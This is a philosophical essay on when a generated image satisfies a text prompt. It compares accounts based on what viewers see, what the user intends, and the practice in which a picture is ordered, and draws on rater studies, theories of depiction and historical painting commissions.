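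Raters in the Gecko study also had the prompt in front of them, so their answers show whether people can see the requested scene once they know what to look for, which is easier than seeing it unaided. Someone who has just read the word "boss" will readily take the woman in the gray suit for one, while someone who sees only the image might say she is a lawyer. A stricter test would ask people to describe the image first and then compare their descriptions with the prompt. *SoS* (2026) came somewhat closer to this by having three raters choose, from a list of five, the culture they would most likely assign to an image. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.551 on a similar measure called Fleiss' kappa.

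### Who is a suitable viewer?

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Richard Wollheim on the Art of Painting*, Wollheim thought that a painting's meaning lies in the experience of "suitably qualified spectators" who view it appropriately. An account of when an image satisfies a prompt needs a similar restriction on viewers, because people see different things in the same image.

Viewers sometimes lack the knowledge to judge whether an image shows what was requested. One prompt that Wiles and colleagues found hard to judge asks for a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. A rater who has never seen one cannot say whether the image shows it. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked their raters about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, 63% of the answers were "unsure". That share fell to 2.5% after the raters saw three reference pictures alongside each image.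 Agreement rose only from 0.47 to 0.57, or to 0.64 when raters could give graded answers, so knowing what the subject looked like did not settle every case.

Cultural knowledge affects what people notice is missing. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people in ten countries to judge images of their own culture. In a picture of a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, someone familiar with the ceremony may notice that the sacred fire is missing, while an outsider may not. Raters found that images missed cultural expectations 44% of the time on average, and in about half of those cases the missing elements included something the prompt had not mentioned.

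Even people from the same country often disagreed about how well an image matched its prompt, with agreement of only 0.32. *Back to the Communities* (2025) gives the example of an image made for the prompt "a person in Switzerland". Two French-speaking Swiss raters gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence with the prompt, and a German-speaking Swiss rater gave it 1. Three ratings prove little about Switzerland, but reference pictures would not obviously resolve this disagreement.

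Other differences come from how closely people look. *TerraVis* (2026) paid people about 8 cents per rating to judge whether images were consistent with the real world. At that rate, someone has to rate an image every 24 seconds to earn 12 dollars an hour. Li and colleagues hired 80 art-school graduates for *Qwen-Image-Bench*, had at least three of them check each image against a detailed checklist, and trained a model on their ratings. On anatomy, that model gave no generator more than 20.9 out of 100. Since an image with no visible defect receives at least 60, at most about 35% of any generator's images can have been free of visible defects. Someone glancing at the picture on a phone would probably miss many of these defects.

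The natural reply is that only competent, informed viewers who look carefully count. This would be circular if "competent" meant "able to see what the image really shows", because the view is supposed to explain what an image shows by what viewers see in it.

The recognition theories suggest an answer to the charge of circularity. One can test whether people recognize dogs in real life and correctly interpret other pictures in the same style, without deciding what the disputed image shows. Similarly, opticians use test plates to identify people with normal color vision, and can then trust those people's reports about a new fabric without knowing its color beforehand. This seems to be a good answer for dogs, desks and letters.

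This circularity can easily recur in practice. Wiles and colleagues also identified a set of "reliable" prompts by removing those on which raters disagreed most, which left 531 of roughly 1,000 collected prompts and 725 of roughly 1,000 skill-testing ones. This is reasonable for ranking generators, and they acknowledge that it may discard meaningful prompts. But agreement on the remaining prompts cannot show that competent viewers agree, because those prompts were selected for agreement.

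Testing the raters' competence probably would not help with the Swiss image, because all three may be competent and still disagree. In that case, the view implies that the image satisfies the prompt for some audiences and not for others. That answer is tolerable if the user knows who will see the picture, but less helpful for a developer who wants one score.

### Six fingers

Even a competent viewer needs background knowledge, and it is not obvious which knowledge should count. Arienti (2018) argues in *Some Concerns with Experientialism about Depiction* that theories based on viewers' experience cannot explain why one piece of information is more suitable than another.

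A viewer who knows cartoons overlooks a cartoon doctor's missing finger because cartoonists often draw hands that way. Similarly, a viewer who knows image generators might overlook a sixth finger on a doctor's hand in a photograph-like image, because generators have often drawn hands badly. If this knowledge counted when judging whether an image shows the requested scene, almost any mistake could be excused as long as generators made it regularly.

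A defender of this view can say that four fingers belong to a style and six fingers are an error. This is surely right, but each is a regular feature of a kind of picture, and everyone can see both. The difference seems to be that cartoonists choose to draw four fingers and their readers accept it, which depends on makers and customs rather than on what viewers see.

### What viewers see in the four images

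The plain image of the boss passes more easily on this view than on the truth view. Competent viewers see a woman reading a letter at a desk, even though the paper could be blank or a dog could be asleep behind the desk. It is less clear that they see a boss, because people who have not read the prompt may see only an office worker.

An instruction such as "There is no dog in the room" also needs care, because people do not see an absence in an image the way they see a desk. The simplest fix is to require that suitable viewers see everything the prompt requests and, after looking properly, nothing it excludes. People seem to find exclusions harder to judge. When Elfatairy and colleagues had three people check each statement about an image, all three agreed on 88.3% of the affirmative statements and 70.2% of the negated ones.

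In the framed-dog image, viewers see a dog in a photograph, and they see the photograph as a flat object hanging in the room. A competent viewer would therefore say that there is no dog with the boss, so the image passes.

Whether viewers see the requested scene can depend on how long they look. If the instruction asks for a boss reading a letter, and the image shows a woman holding one with the writing facing the viewer, people who glance at it see a boss reading. Once they notice which way the writing faces, they are more likely to see a woman holding up a letter she cannot read. If suitable viewers are careful ones, the image fails, though a hurried rater might give it 4 out of 5.

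On this view, the white sheet with the prompt written on it fails because people do not see a boss in the lettering, so no special rule about pictorial content is needed. They can read the sentence and imagine her, but they could do that just as well if someone read it aloud.

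## The view that the maker's or user's intention decides

Viewers can agree about what they see in a picture and still be wrong about whom it depicts. Wollheim sometimes looked at Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII and saw Charles Laughton, an actor who had played the king on film. If everyone in the gallery had watched the same film, they might all see Laughton, but the portrait would still be of Henry. According to Wollheim, this is because Holbein meant people to see Henry.

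Many philosophers agree that a picture depicts only what someone intended it to depict. A similar view about prompts is that an image satisfies a prompt when it shows what the user meant. This view is at least as natural, because people who ask for a picture usually have something in mind.

### What the standard of correctness is for

Newall's *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness* describes two kinds of case in which seeing something in a surface isn't enough for the surface to depict it. First, people can see something in a picture that it doesn't depict. Newall sees a friend's face in a portrait by Pontormo, though the sitter was a Florentine nobleman. Second, people can see things in a surface that isn't a picture at all, such as a stained wall. Wollheim's standard of correctness handles both cases, because it says that a surface depicts only what its maker intends viewers to see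 in it. The portrait doesn't depict the friend because Pontormo intended viewers to see the nobleman, and the stain depicts nothing because it has no maker.

Terrone's *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction* distinguishes four things that a standard of correctness can fix. The first is the kind of thing a picture shows. The animal at a saint's feet in a sixteenth-century engraving is a lamb, though some art historians saw a sleeping dog. The second is the individual shown, as with Henry. The third is which visible features belong to the subject. Viewers would be wrong to take the green stripe down the face of Matisse's wife for a birthmark. The fourth is the time and place of the scene, in the real world or a fictional one. People can't see the date in Goya's *The Third of May 1808*, but they misunderstand the painting if they take it to show an event in another century.

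Sometimes the standard leaves one of these open. Heidegger took the shoes in a painting by Van Gogh to be a peasant's, Meyer Schapiro argued that they were Van Gogh's own, and Derrida doubted that they were even a pair. Terrone thinks viewers can understand the painting without deciding who is right, as long as they see it as showing shoes somewhere in western Europe in the 1880s.

Newall argues that the maker's intention has this authority because handmade pictures are reliable only about what their makers meant to convey. Medical researchers have diagnosed various diseases, including breast cancer, from the shape of a breast in Rembrandt's *Bathsheba*, for which his companion Hendrickje Stoffels probably modeled. Newall holds that if she had cancer and Rembrandt did not know it, he depicted a shape typical of a tumor but not a tumor. Rembrandt was free to alter, invent or borrow any detail,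 and a doctor would rather diagnose from a snapshot than from a drawing. A community could decide what its paintings depict in some other way, such as by popular vote, but paintings would then be much less useful for communication.

### Choosing among resemblances

Intention also helps with an old problem for the idea that pictures represent things by resembling them. A pencil sketch of Barack Obama is flat, gray and the size of a postcard, so in most respects it resembles other sketches more than it resembles Obama. Catharine Abell and Ben Blumson hold that the resemblances relevant to what a picture represents are the ones somebody intends. They build on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what it is for a speaker to mean something. On his account, a customer who taps an empty coffee cup means that she wants more, because she intends the waiter to bring some, and to do so partly because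 he recognizes her intention.

In Abell's version, a picture depicts an object if it bears intended resemblances to it that together capture how the object looks overall. Blumson's analysis, in *Depiction and Intention*, stays closer to Grice. Slightly simplified, one thing depicts another if and only if someone intends that, should it reach an audience of a certain type:

1. it resembles the other thing in a certain respect,
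2. the audience recognizes this resemblance,
3. the audience infers, partly from the resemblance, that someone intends to produce an effect in them, and
4. the effect comes about partly because they recognize these intentions.

The effect may simply be a belief. The words "should it reach an audience" cover pictures that perhaps nobody will see, such as a treasure map a pirate leaves for his heirs in case he dies before digging up the gold.

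Blumson interprets intention broadly. An intention can be tacit, like those of someone walking or driving, so nobody has to plan a picture in detail. It can also belong to someone other than the maker. An artist who finds driftwood that looks like a spade can make it depict a spade by exhibiting it so that people notice the resemblance.

Intention isn't enough by itself. Blumson imagines a madman who scribbles on a page and expects people to recognize a mountain landscape in Tibet. The madman has all the required intentions, but the scribble doesn't depict Tibet, so Blumson revises the analysis to exclude it. Resemblance isn't enough either. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that by chance looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The trail doesn't depict Churchill, because only the likeness connects it with him.

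### The order and the picture

An intention can affect the fit between a prompt and an image at two points. It can decide what the image depicts, which is the question that Wollheim and the followers of Grice discuss. It can also decide what the prompt requests. In the notation of the truth view, this second idea replaces *D*(*y*), the scenes in which the words of the prompt are true, with *M*(*u*), the scenes that would fulfill what user *u* meant by those words:

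*C*(*x*) ⊆ *M*(*u*)

The two sets can differ a lot. In video games, a "boss" is a powerful enemy that players fight at the end of a level. A game designer who types "A boss reads a letter at a desk" may mean a horned giant with reading glasses. The woman in the gray suit makes the sentence true in its usual sense, but she isn't what the designer meant.

It would be a mistake to let the user's intention decide both what the instruction asks for and what the image depicts. Suppose a user asks for a saint with a lamb asleep at her feet, and the animal in the image looks as much like a dog as a lamb. If the user's intention decided what the image depicts, as the engraver's did, the animal would be a lamb and the image would automatically satisfy the instruction. But when someone commissions a painting of a lamb, their intention decides only what was ordered. The painter's intention decides what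 the painting depicts, so the customer can't make an ambiguous animal a lamb by having wanted one. With a generated image, it isn't obvious who, if anyone, takes the painter's place.

### An ambulance that nobody intended

Joseph Masotti argues in *Depiction and synthetic images* that generated images are counterexamples to the idea that depiction requires a maker's intention. If so, a theory of depiction has to account for them without relying on such an intention.

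The problem is especially clear with mistakes, such as the ambulance that three models drew on a rural road after the prompt had ruled it out. The user wanted no ambulance, and the developers wanted their system to follow prompts but had no thoughts about this road. Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, see no reason to think that image generators have mental states. So nobody intended viewers to see an ambulance. By Wollheim's definition, the image therefore doesn't depict one and satisfies the instruction to leave it out, which is absurd because anyone can see the ambulance.

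Accepting intentions from people other than the maker doesn't solve this problem. A user who publishes the image may come to intend that people see an ambulance in it, but one who deletes it because it shows an ambulance never forms that intention.

In a related case, Blumson holds that if someone drops a Polaroid camera, it photographs their foot, and nobody ever becomes aware of the print, then the print isn't a depiction. It is still a natural sign of the foot, much as a footprint is. This makes the verdict on the Polaroid easier to accept, but it doesn't help much with the generated image, because no ambulance on a rural road caused it.

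Masotti considers three ways out. The first is a theory of depiction that doesn't appeal to intentions. Masotti argues that generated images provide serious counterexamples to such theories too, in addition to their older problems. Chance likenesses are one difficulty. Suppose a generator produces a face for "a man waiting for a bus" and it happens to match a dentist in Leeds. The dentist's patients will see him in the image, and a defender of the theory needs some reason other than intention to deny that it depicts him.

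The second option is to keep an intentional standard but revise it. Masotti examines several revised versions and doubts that they are plausible. One candidate would adapt Hopkins's view that an accidental snapshot depicts whatever was in front of the camera because the camera's designer intended this. The developers of a generator could similarly intend each image to depict whatever its prompt describes. Newall objects to Hopkins's view on the grounds that people would understand accidental photographs in the same way even if the inventor Louis Daguerre had intended something different. The adapted version has a further problem, because an intention to show what the prompt describes does not cover an ambulance that the prompt excludes.

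The last option is that generated images don't depict anything. This removes the counterexamples, but Masotti objects that it has counterintuitive implications, including for ethics. For instance, someone who generated a humiliating picture of a colleague could truthfully say that it wasn't a picture of her. This view would also mean that no generated image could satisfy a request for a depiction. Masotti concludes that none of the three options is satisfactory.

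The ambulance is a convincing counterexample to the claim that someone must intend everything an image depicts, though intentions may still matter. Viewers can tell by looking that a vehicle is an ambulance, but not which of two identical twins an image shows. This suggests a compromise based on Terrone's four categories. What viewers see in a generated image could settle most questions about kinds and features, while the image's history settles which individuals it shows. This compromise would still need an account of which part of the history matters.

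### How far the user's intention reaches

Deepfakes are pictures and videos that learning algorithms produce by modifying existing recordings or generating new ones. Pierini argues in *Deepfakes and depiction* (2023) that a deepfake depicts its subject only to the extent that its creator intends it to, because the creator has about as much intentional control as someone who draws or paints. Pierini extends this account to images from generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E.

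The comparison with drawing is plausible for someone who spends days fitting one actor's face to another's body, but less so for someone who types four words. Young and Terrone instead compare prompting with gardening. A gardener who sows sunflower seeds gets sunflowers, and can prune them and wait to see what happens, but can't shape them as a painter can. Likewise, a user who types "watercolour painting of a London street" gets a London street without choosing its buildings or the people on it. Young and Terrone conclude that a generator such as Midjourney is an artistic medium, since it has no intentions of its own and is too unpredictable to be an ordinary tool.

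Young and Terrone say, for example, that a user can't ask Midjourney for a sunflower that takes up exactly a third of the canvas. That limit probably doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra when it draws by writing program code, but most users wouldn't specify a picture in such detail even if they could. Although Young and Terrone are writing about art and not depiction, their comparison reasonably suggests that a user's intention covers London and the watercolor but hardly ever a detail like the third window from the left.

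By selecting an image, a user can come to intend details that the prompt never mentioned. *On Vector Agency* describes a user who generates a series of images, picks the most compelling one, refines the prompt and repeats the process until the result meets expectations. If the user picks one version of the street because it has a red bus, the user now intends viewers to see the bus.

Newall imagines a society that uses photographs in a similar way. Its photographers take pictures at random and file them by what people can see in them. To depict a horse, a photographer picks a picture from the horse file, perhaps a photograph of a cloud, and exhibits it under the title "Horse". Newall thinks no actual society does this because it would give up the chief advantage of photographs, their reliable record of what was in front of the camera. A generated image has no such record, so letting the person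 who selects and titles it decide what it stands for makes much more sense than it does for a photograph.

Viewers who don't know where a realistic image came from still can't be sure, as Pierini points out, whether to interpret it by what was in front of a camera or by what its creator meant. Many probably assume it is a photograph. In the first experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognized real photographs as real about 62% of the time, but generated faces as generated only about 20% of the time. Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, argues that realistic synthetic media reduce people's ability to show one another things, even if they give people more ways to tell one another things.

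### A man with a gray beard

Suppose a user types "Karl Marx" and gets a portrait of an old man with a bushy gray beard, whom anyone familiar with photographs of Marx would recognize. It might be a picture of Marx because of the name in the prompt, the photographs in the training data, or the user's decision to keep it, or it might only look like him.

A generated image of Abraham Lincoln looks like him mainly because the model was trained on photographs of him. Magnus imagines that Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy. Photographs of him would have looked different, and images from a model trained on them probably would have too. The engineers' and the user's beliefs about Lincoln matter little. A photograph of a photograph still depends mechanically on the original subject, and Magnus argues that a generated image does too, though by a more complicated route.

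This route can't single out Marx by itself, because the model learned about beards and coats from pictures of many other people, and some of its pictures of Marx probably showed paintings or statues. Suppose another user types "elderly Victorian philosopher with an enormous beard" and happens to get the same face. Photographs of Marx may have influenced this image just as much, but it would be odd to say the user had received a portrait of Marx.

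The name matters because it links the request to pictures labelled with Marx's name. In the blog post *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, Magnus reports that Midjourney reliably produced likenesses of Marx when his name was spelled correctly. The misspelling "Karl Marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a doorknob and a scruffy man in glasses.

Magnus relates this to a point from the philosopher Kendall Walton. People who rely on verbal descriptions may confuse a house with a horse, because the words are similar, while people who look at a house or a picture of one are more likely to confuse it with a barn. Magnus concludes that generated images are vulnerable to both kinds of error, and so give less direct access to their subjects than photographs do. A current system that rewrites prompts might well correct "Marks" to "Marx", but it would still rely on the name to determine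 whose face to depict.

Spelling mistakes also show that the name typed and the user's intention can differ. A user who typed "Karl Marks" may have meant Marx, but that doesn't make the jar of ointment a picture of him. Another user might think Karl was one of the Marx Brothers, type "Karl Marx" hoping for a comedian with a cigar, and get the bearded philosopher. That image seems to be of Karl Marx, even though the user wanted someone else. One could reply that the user did intend to get whoever bears the name "Karl Marx". That keeps intention in the explanation, but the public use of the name then mostly determines whom the image should show.

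Selection can give an image a subject it didn't have. The user who asked for a Victorian philosopher may notice the likeness and put the image on a slide headed "Karl Marx", where it will represent Marx. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly note that an image of a cat can represent cats in general or one particular cat, depending on the context. But the first user's image seems to have been of Marx before the user looked at it, without any selection.

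The generated portrait seems to be a picture of Marx, rather than something that only resembles him, because the user's use of his name and the labeled pictures from which the model learned his face together connect it to him. The ant's trail wasn't a picture of Churchill because only a likeness connected it to him. The labeled pictures don't have to include photographs. A generated portrait of George Washington is based on paintings and sculptures, and therefore on what artists believed about him, but it is still natural to call it a picture of Washington.

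### Meaning something and accepting it

A user's acceptance of an image is not enough to show that it satisfies the prompt, even though people often discover what they like only when they see it. Ludwig Wittgenstein made fun of a similar theory, that people want whatever makes their desire go away. On that theory, he said, if someone wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, he must have wanted the punch.

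A user's acceptance of an image is also a poor test of whether it satisfies the prompt. A user who meant the flying kind of bat may get a boy with a baseball bat and keep the picture because he is charming, but would readily admit that the prompt wasn't supposed to mean that. Another user who asks for a room with no dog may accept an incorrect image because they don't notice the dog asleep under the desk.

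Rejection is harder to interpret. A user who looks at the woman in the gray suit and says "I wanted someone older" may be reporting an earlier intention or a preference that began a moment ago. Having pictured someone older while typing doesn't settle the matter, since people picture many details they don't mean to require. A user can also exclude something without having thought of it beforehand. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, someone asks a friend to show the children a game, and the friend teaches them to gamble with dice. The first person can truthfully say "I didn't mean that sort of game" even if dice had never occurred to them.

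A rough test is to ask what the user would have said about the detail before seeing any images. If the user would have said "no gambling, of course", they had tacitly excluded gambling. A user who wouldn't have minded how old the boss was had left the age open, so the wish for an older boss is new. The test is imperfect because asking can create an opinion the user didn't have, but it avoids treating every change of mind as a mistake by the system.

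What a user means can also change over a series of revisions. The original prompt allowed the boss to wear anything. But if the user keeps the gray suit through four rounds of changes and asks only for a larger desk in the fifth, the user probably now means the suit to stay. An image that replaces it with a red sweater fails.

### What the user meant by "no dog"

The plain image of the boss, the desk and the letter satisfies most users who type the prompt, including those who vaguely pictured a man at the desk, but not the game designer who meant a horned giant by "boss".

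Whether the framed-dog image passes depends on why the user mentioned dogs. One user wants the boss to be alone with the letter and doesn't mind a photograph of a spaniel. Another is making the picture for a child who is terrified of dogs, so they meant that no dog should be visible anywhere. The image satisfies the first user but not the second, although both typed the same words. On the truth view and the viewers' view, it passes for both.

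A user who meant an ordinary scene of someone reading will reject the turned letter, because the boss can't see the writing. In a comic, though, an illustrator might turn a letter around so that the audience could read it, and expect them to understand that the boss was reading it too. On a Gricean account, the direction of the writing would not be one of the intended resemblances, so the drawing could depict a boss reading. No illustrator made the generated image. A user could use it this way in a comic, but that wouldn't show that the user meant this by the prompt.

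The white sheet fails anyone who meant a picture of a boss, since the lettering doesn't resemble one in any relevant way. It would be exactly right for a user who was designing a poster and wanted only the words, though nobody could have guessed this from the prompt. The same is true of the frightened child. Few people would blame a human illustrator for missing what these customers had never mentioned.

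## The view that the practice in which a picture is ordered decides

If an illustrator and a sign painter each receive the sentence "A boss reads a letter at a desk; there is no dog in the room", the illustrator will draw an office and the sign painter will paint the words. Both have read the order correctly, because illustrators' customers order scenes and sign painters' customers order lettering, and everyone involved knows this in advance.

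On the view that practice decides, every instruction for a picture relies on shared expectations like these. In its strongest form, the view is that no relation between a text and an image counts as satisfaction until a practice settles which relation people want. An image has to make a description true only in practices where people use descriptions to order scenes. The customer's intention also matters, but only to the extent that someone who knows the trade could infer it from the order. This explains why nobody blames the illustrator who was never told about a child's fear of dogs.

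### Pictures within symbol systems

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave convention an even larger role in *Languages of Art* (1968). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman held that a picture represents an object by denoting it, much as a name denotes its bearer, and that resemblance doesn't explain this relation. One of his reasons was that it is unclear what a portrait should resemble. A sitter is a human being, a mass of cells, and perhaps also a violinist and somebody's friend, and the artist can't copy all of these at once.

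Goodman concluded that pictures represent things within symbol systems, which are sets of rules linking symbols to what they stand for. He considered pictures and words equally conventional but thought their systems had different structures. A letter stays the same letter in many handwritings, whereas the slightest change in the thickness or color of a line in a picture can change what the picture represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics*, which symbols a community adopts depends largely on what is customary, or "entrenched", there.

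Critics point out that Goodman never stated a single rule connecting marks with objects, although he wrote of a traditional Western system of representation. His theory also has difficulty explaining inaccurate portraits. If the marks and the rules alone determine whom a portrait denotes, a very inaccurate portrait should denote someone other than its sitter, or nobody.

Guitar tablature, a notation that shows players where to put their fingers, is conventional, yet people who have learned some of it can work out new cases for themselves. This weakens another objection critics raise, that pictures, unlike foreign words, need very little teaching.

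The practice view could be true even if Goodman's theory is false. People may recognize a dog in a picture without any convention, but a convention could still be needed to make a picture of a dog the right response to an order.

Goodman distinguished what a picture represents from what kind of picture it is, a distinction that is useful even to people who reject the rest of his account. "Goya's portrait represents the Duke of Wellington" describes a relation between a painting and a man. "Rubens' painting represents Pegasus" can't describe such a relation, because Pegasus never existed, so Goodman took it to describe the kind of picture the painting is. Kortbein, in notes on the book, quotes Goodman's proposal to speak of a "unicorn-picture" or a "man-picture" in such cases. A man-picture need not be a picture of any particular man, and a cartoon that draws a government minister as a fox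 is both a fox-picture and a picture of the minister.

A user who enters the prompt about the boss is asking for a boss-picture, but "Churchill sits at a desk" is less clear. A newspaper that orders this wants a picture of Churchill himself, while a costume designer might be happy with any Churchill-picture, including one of an actor in the right hat. Since the words are the same, the difference must come from what each customer is known to use pictures for.

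### One name for several tasks

Hutchinson and colleagues make a similar argument about image generators. They point out that the term "text-to-image" means only that a text goes in and an image comes out. They compare it with "text-to-text", which could mean translation, paraphrase or summary. Nobody could mark an output as right or wrong without knowing which task was intended.

Their example of "a painting of a horse" shows why this matters, since the phrase may call for a painterly style or for a scene with a painting in it. On the truth view, someone has to choose between these readings before the test can begin. Knowing the task often settles the choice. If an interior designer is using a generator to furnish pictures of living rooms, the phrase means a framed canvas on the wall.

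A text can also relate to an image without describing the scene in it. Hutchinson and colleagues cite the Cooper Hewitt Design Museum's guidelines, which separate descriptions from captions. One portrait might be described as showing Michelle Obama sitting and looking directly at us, while its caption gives her full name and the year and place of her birth. A picture can't show that someone was born in Chicago in 1964, so the caption would be nearly impossible to satisfy as a description, even though any decent portrait of her would suit it as a caption.

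In other cases the text reports someone's reaction to an image, gives background information, or describes a long event of which the image captures one moment. Suppose an editor orders a picture to go with the sentence "The negotiations lasted eleven weeks." A photorealistic image of exhausted people around a table would work very well, although nothing in it shows how long they have been there. Hutchinson and colleagues would call this an event-to-image-moment task, and they think any meaningful relation between a text and an image could define its own task.

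They complained in 2022 that the papers introducing the leading generators had not specified which of these tasks was intended. The generators could take any prompt and produce any image. The training data didn't settle the question either, since text that accompanies pictures on the web can have almost any relation to them.

This is a good argument that someone has to choose a relation before judging an image, but it doesn't follow that the practice alone then decides whether the image is faithful. Once everyone agrees that the task is to depict a described scene, the next question is whether the description is true of the scene in the picture, and the truth view already covers that.

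### What painters' contracts left out

People ordered pictures in words long before image generators existed, and some of their orders survive. In fifteenth-century Italy, clients commissioned most of the better paintings. The art historian Michael Baxandall (1978), in *Pittura ed esperienze sociali nell'Italia del Quattrocento*, identifies three main concerns in their contracts: what to paint, the terms of payment and delivery, and the quality of the colors, above all gold and ultramarine, an expensive blue made from imported lapis lazuli. A contract of 1408 required blue worth two florins an ounce for the Virgin Mary and allowed blue worth one florin an ounce for the rest of the picture.

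Clients were usually much less precise about the subject. In 1485 Domenico Ghirlandaio agreed to paint an Adoration of the Magi for a Florentine hospital. In the English translation that SUNY Oneonta provides, the contract states the price of the blue but never mentions the Magi. It required Ghirlandaio to follow the figures and composition in a drawing. Baxandall thinks clients often asked for drawings because it was hard to describe in words the sort of figures they wanted. Fra Bernardo, the friar who wrote out the contract, was to judge the finished panel. He could consult anyone he liked, and could reduce the price of 115 florins if he thought the panel was worth less.

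A society of bakers in Siena specified more when they ordered a picture of St. Barbara in 1478. They wanted her in a golden chair and a robe of crimson brocade, with two flying angels holding a crown over her head. For the Nativity above her, they listed the Virgin, the child, Joseph, the ox and the ass, and asked for the rest "the way it is customary".

Historians disagree about how much freedom painters had. Gilbert (1998), in *What Did the Renaissance Patron Buy?*, challenges the common opinion that clients controlled the details. He finds that most contracts give little more than a title, such as "Saint Jerome". Clients may have added instructions in conversation, but Gilbert notes that these would not have bound the painter as the contract did. He knows of only two written supplements. One, for an altarpiece by Sassetta in 1439, consists almost entirely of names and lets the painter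 surround the Virgin with angels however he thinks best.

Some clients wanted even less control. In 1390 the merchant Francesco Datini ordered a religious painting through an agent in Florence. He wanted figures that would stir pious feelings, and he considered it part of the painter's job to think of a scene that would do so. When the agent kept asking him to choose, Datini tried to cancel the order, complaining that the painter didn't know how to come up with a devout subject.

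An unmentioned detail in such an order could be open, but it could also be so well established that nobody needed to mention it. A contract of 1461 required Benozzo Gozzoli to paint saints in their "suitable and usual" costumes. Painting a saint in the wrong clothes would have broken the agreement, although no clause described the right ones. Sassetta, by contrast, was free to decide on the angels around his Virgin. The practice view explains this difference better than its rivals. It also explains how an image of a Hindu wedding can go wrong by leaving out a sacred fire that the prompt never mentioned.

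Isabella d'Este, the marchioness of Mantua, left much less to custom. *Isabella instructs Perugino*, on the site Italian Renaissance Learning Resources, reproduces her 1503 letter ordering a battle between Chastity and Lasciviousness from the painter Perugino. Pallas, Diana, Venus and Cupid had to appear, and she specified which of them could be wounded and where. Perugino could choose the nymphs' poses and leave out minor figures if the picture became too crowded, but he could not add anyone. Gilbert notes that in one collection of about twenty-five contracts, hers is the only one this complex. She presumably banned additions because painters normally felt free to make them.

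### A crowded Last Supper

Seventy years later, Paolo Veronese finished a Last Supper for the dining hall of a Dominican monastery in Venice. Besides Christ and the twelve apostles, it showed sixty-one people, including German soldiers, a servant with a bloody nose and a buffoon holding a parrot. On July 18, 1573, the Venetian Inquisition, a church court that searched for heresy, summoned him to explain the extra figures.

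Kaplan (1997), in *Veronese and the Inquisition*, translates the record of the hearing. Veronese said he had painted the buffoon for ornament, "as is customary". He agreed that only Christ and the apostles had been at the supper, but said he filled any spare space with figures. Nobody had told him to include Germans or buffoons, he said, but his commission was to embellish the picture as he saw fit, and the picture was large enough to hold many people.

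No contract survives, so we have only Veronese's word for this, and he gave it to people who could punish him. But Kaplan confirms that patrons and workshops had for centuries expected painters to fill sacred scenes with details from contemporary life. Veronese had painted several similar feasts for other monasteries without getting into trouble. By the standards of his trade, he had to show Christ and his apostles at supper but could largely choose the rest of the company.

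The tribunal's members, by contrast, thought that ornaments must suit the subject, and they suspected that drunken Germans at the Last Supper mocked the Mass. Veronese conceded that buffoons did not belong at the supper, but argued that he had put them outside the place where Christ sat. The tribunal ordered him to correct the painting within three months at his own expense.

He didn't change any of the figures, but he added an inscription that made the painting a Feast in the House of Levi, a banquet from the Gospels at which Christ eats with tax collectors and sinners. The authorities left the painting alone, although Kaplan observes that it doesn't fit the new title very well, since the Pharisees who object to Christ's company are missing.

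The judges at the hearing were not the customers, and Kaplan argues that their main motive was political. Venice had just made a separate peace with the Ottoman Empire and needed to reassure an angry pope of its loyalty to the Church. The hearing is therefore better evidence of what painters thought they could add than of what the monks had ordered, and it does not establish that the same picture failed one instruction and satisfied another.

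### A portrait that had to please

In *Gibson v. Cranage*, an 1878 Michigan Supreme Court case, only the customer could decide whether a portrait was satisfactory. Gibson had offered to have a small photograph of Cranage's dead daughter made into a large portrait. According to Cranage, they agreed that he did not have to accept or pay for it unless it satisfied him perfectly in every detail. Gibson's account was much the same.

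Cranage rejected the portrait. Gibson couldn't find out exactly what was wrong with it, but sent it back to the artist for changes. Cranage refused to look at the new version until the trial, where he found the same faults.

The court ruled for Cranage. It accepted that the picture might be excellent and that he perhaps ought to have been satisfied, but the agreement gave him alone the right to decide. The order required his approval without saying how the artist could get it. It forbade no particular detail, but Cranage could refuse the picture because of any detail he disliked.

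Without such a clause, a portrait painter's customer had less power. In *Francois v. Ocks* (1854), the New York Court of Common Pleas held that anyone who undertakes a portrait must produce a good likeness, and that the customer need not accept anything else. But the customer's displeasure did not settle whether this portrait was a good likeness. That was a question for the trial justice, who had heard conflicting evidence.

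In the Michigan case, the judges decided only whether Cranage had to pay, not whether the portrait showed his daughter, so the case doesn't make a customer's acceptance the test of faithfulness. Their remark that he ought to have been satisfied would make little sense if a good portrait were just one he liked. People who use image generators can also reject any image for any reason, but that doesn't turn every prompt into an order for whatever they will like.

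### When the custom is bad, or there isn't one

If practice decides whether an image is correct, a bad practice seems able to make a bad image correct. Suppose generators keep drawing ambulances that prompts have excluded, and users get so used to this that they erase the ambulances without complaining. People who ask for a road without an ambulance would then normally receive a road with one.

The best reply is that a practice includes the standards people hold one another to, as well as what regularly happens. Users who ask for "no ambulance" and then erase the one that appears are treating it as a mistake. If they stopped treating it as a mistake because "no ambulance" had come to mean something else, the image would no longer be wrong.

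The reply is harder to defend when people do accept the custom. At a magazine whose editors and illustrators all assume that a boss is a man, an editor might return the picture of the woman in the gray suit as not what was ordered. A defender of the practice view can call the custom unjust and still admit that the picture broke it, or can appeal to the wider practice of speaking English, in which "boss" applies to women too. The second answer requires a way to decide which practice takes priority. The same problem arose in Venice, where a painters' custom and a church court's rule led to opposite judgments of one picture.

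Image generation may be too new to have a settled practice in which everyone knows what they can take for granted. Some people write prompts as if they were briefing an illustrator, others as if they were searching a photo library, and others paste in a caption. A language model may then rewrite the prompt under rules the user has never seen.

People can still borrow expectations from older trades, and they can write down whatever those expectations leave unsettled, as Isabella did when she ruled out extra figures. Where neither helps, the defender should probably accept that there is no single right answer. If someone types "a painting of a horse" and gives no hint of what it is for, either kind of picture seems acceptable.

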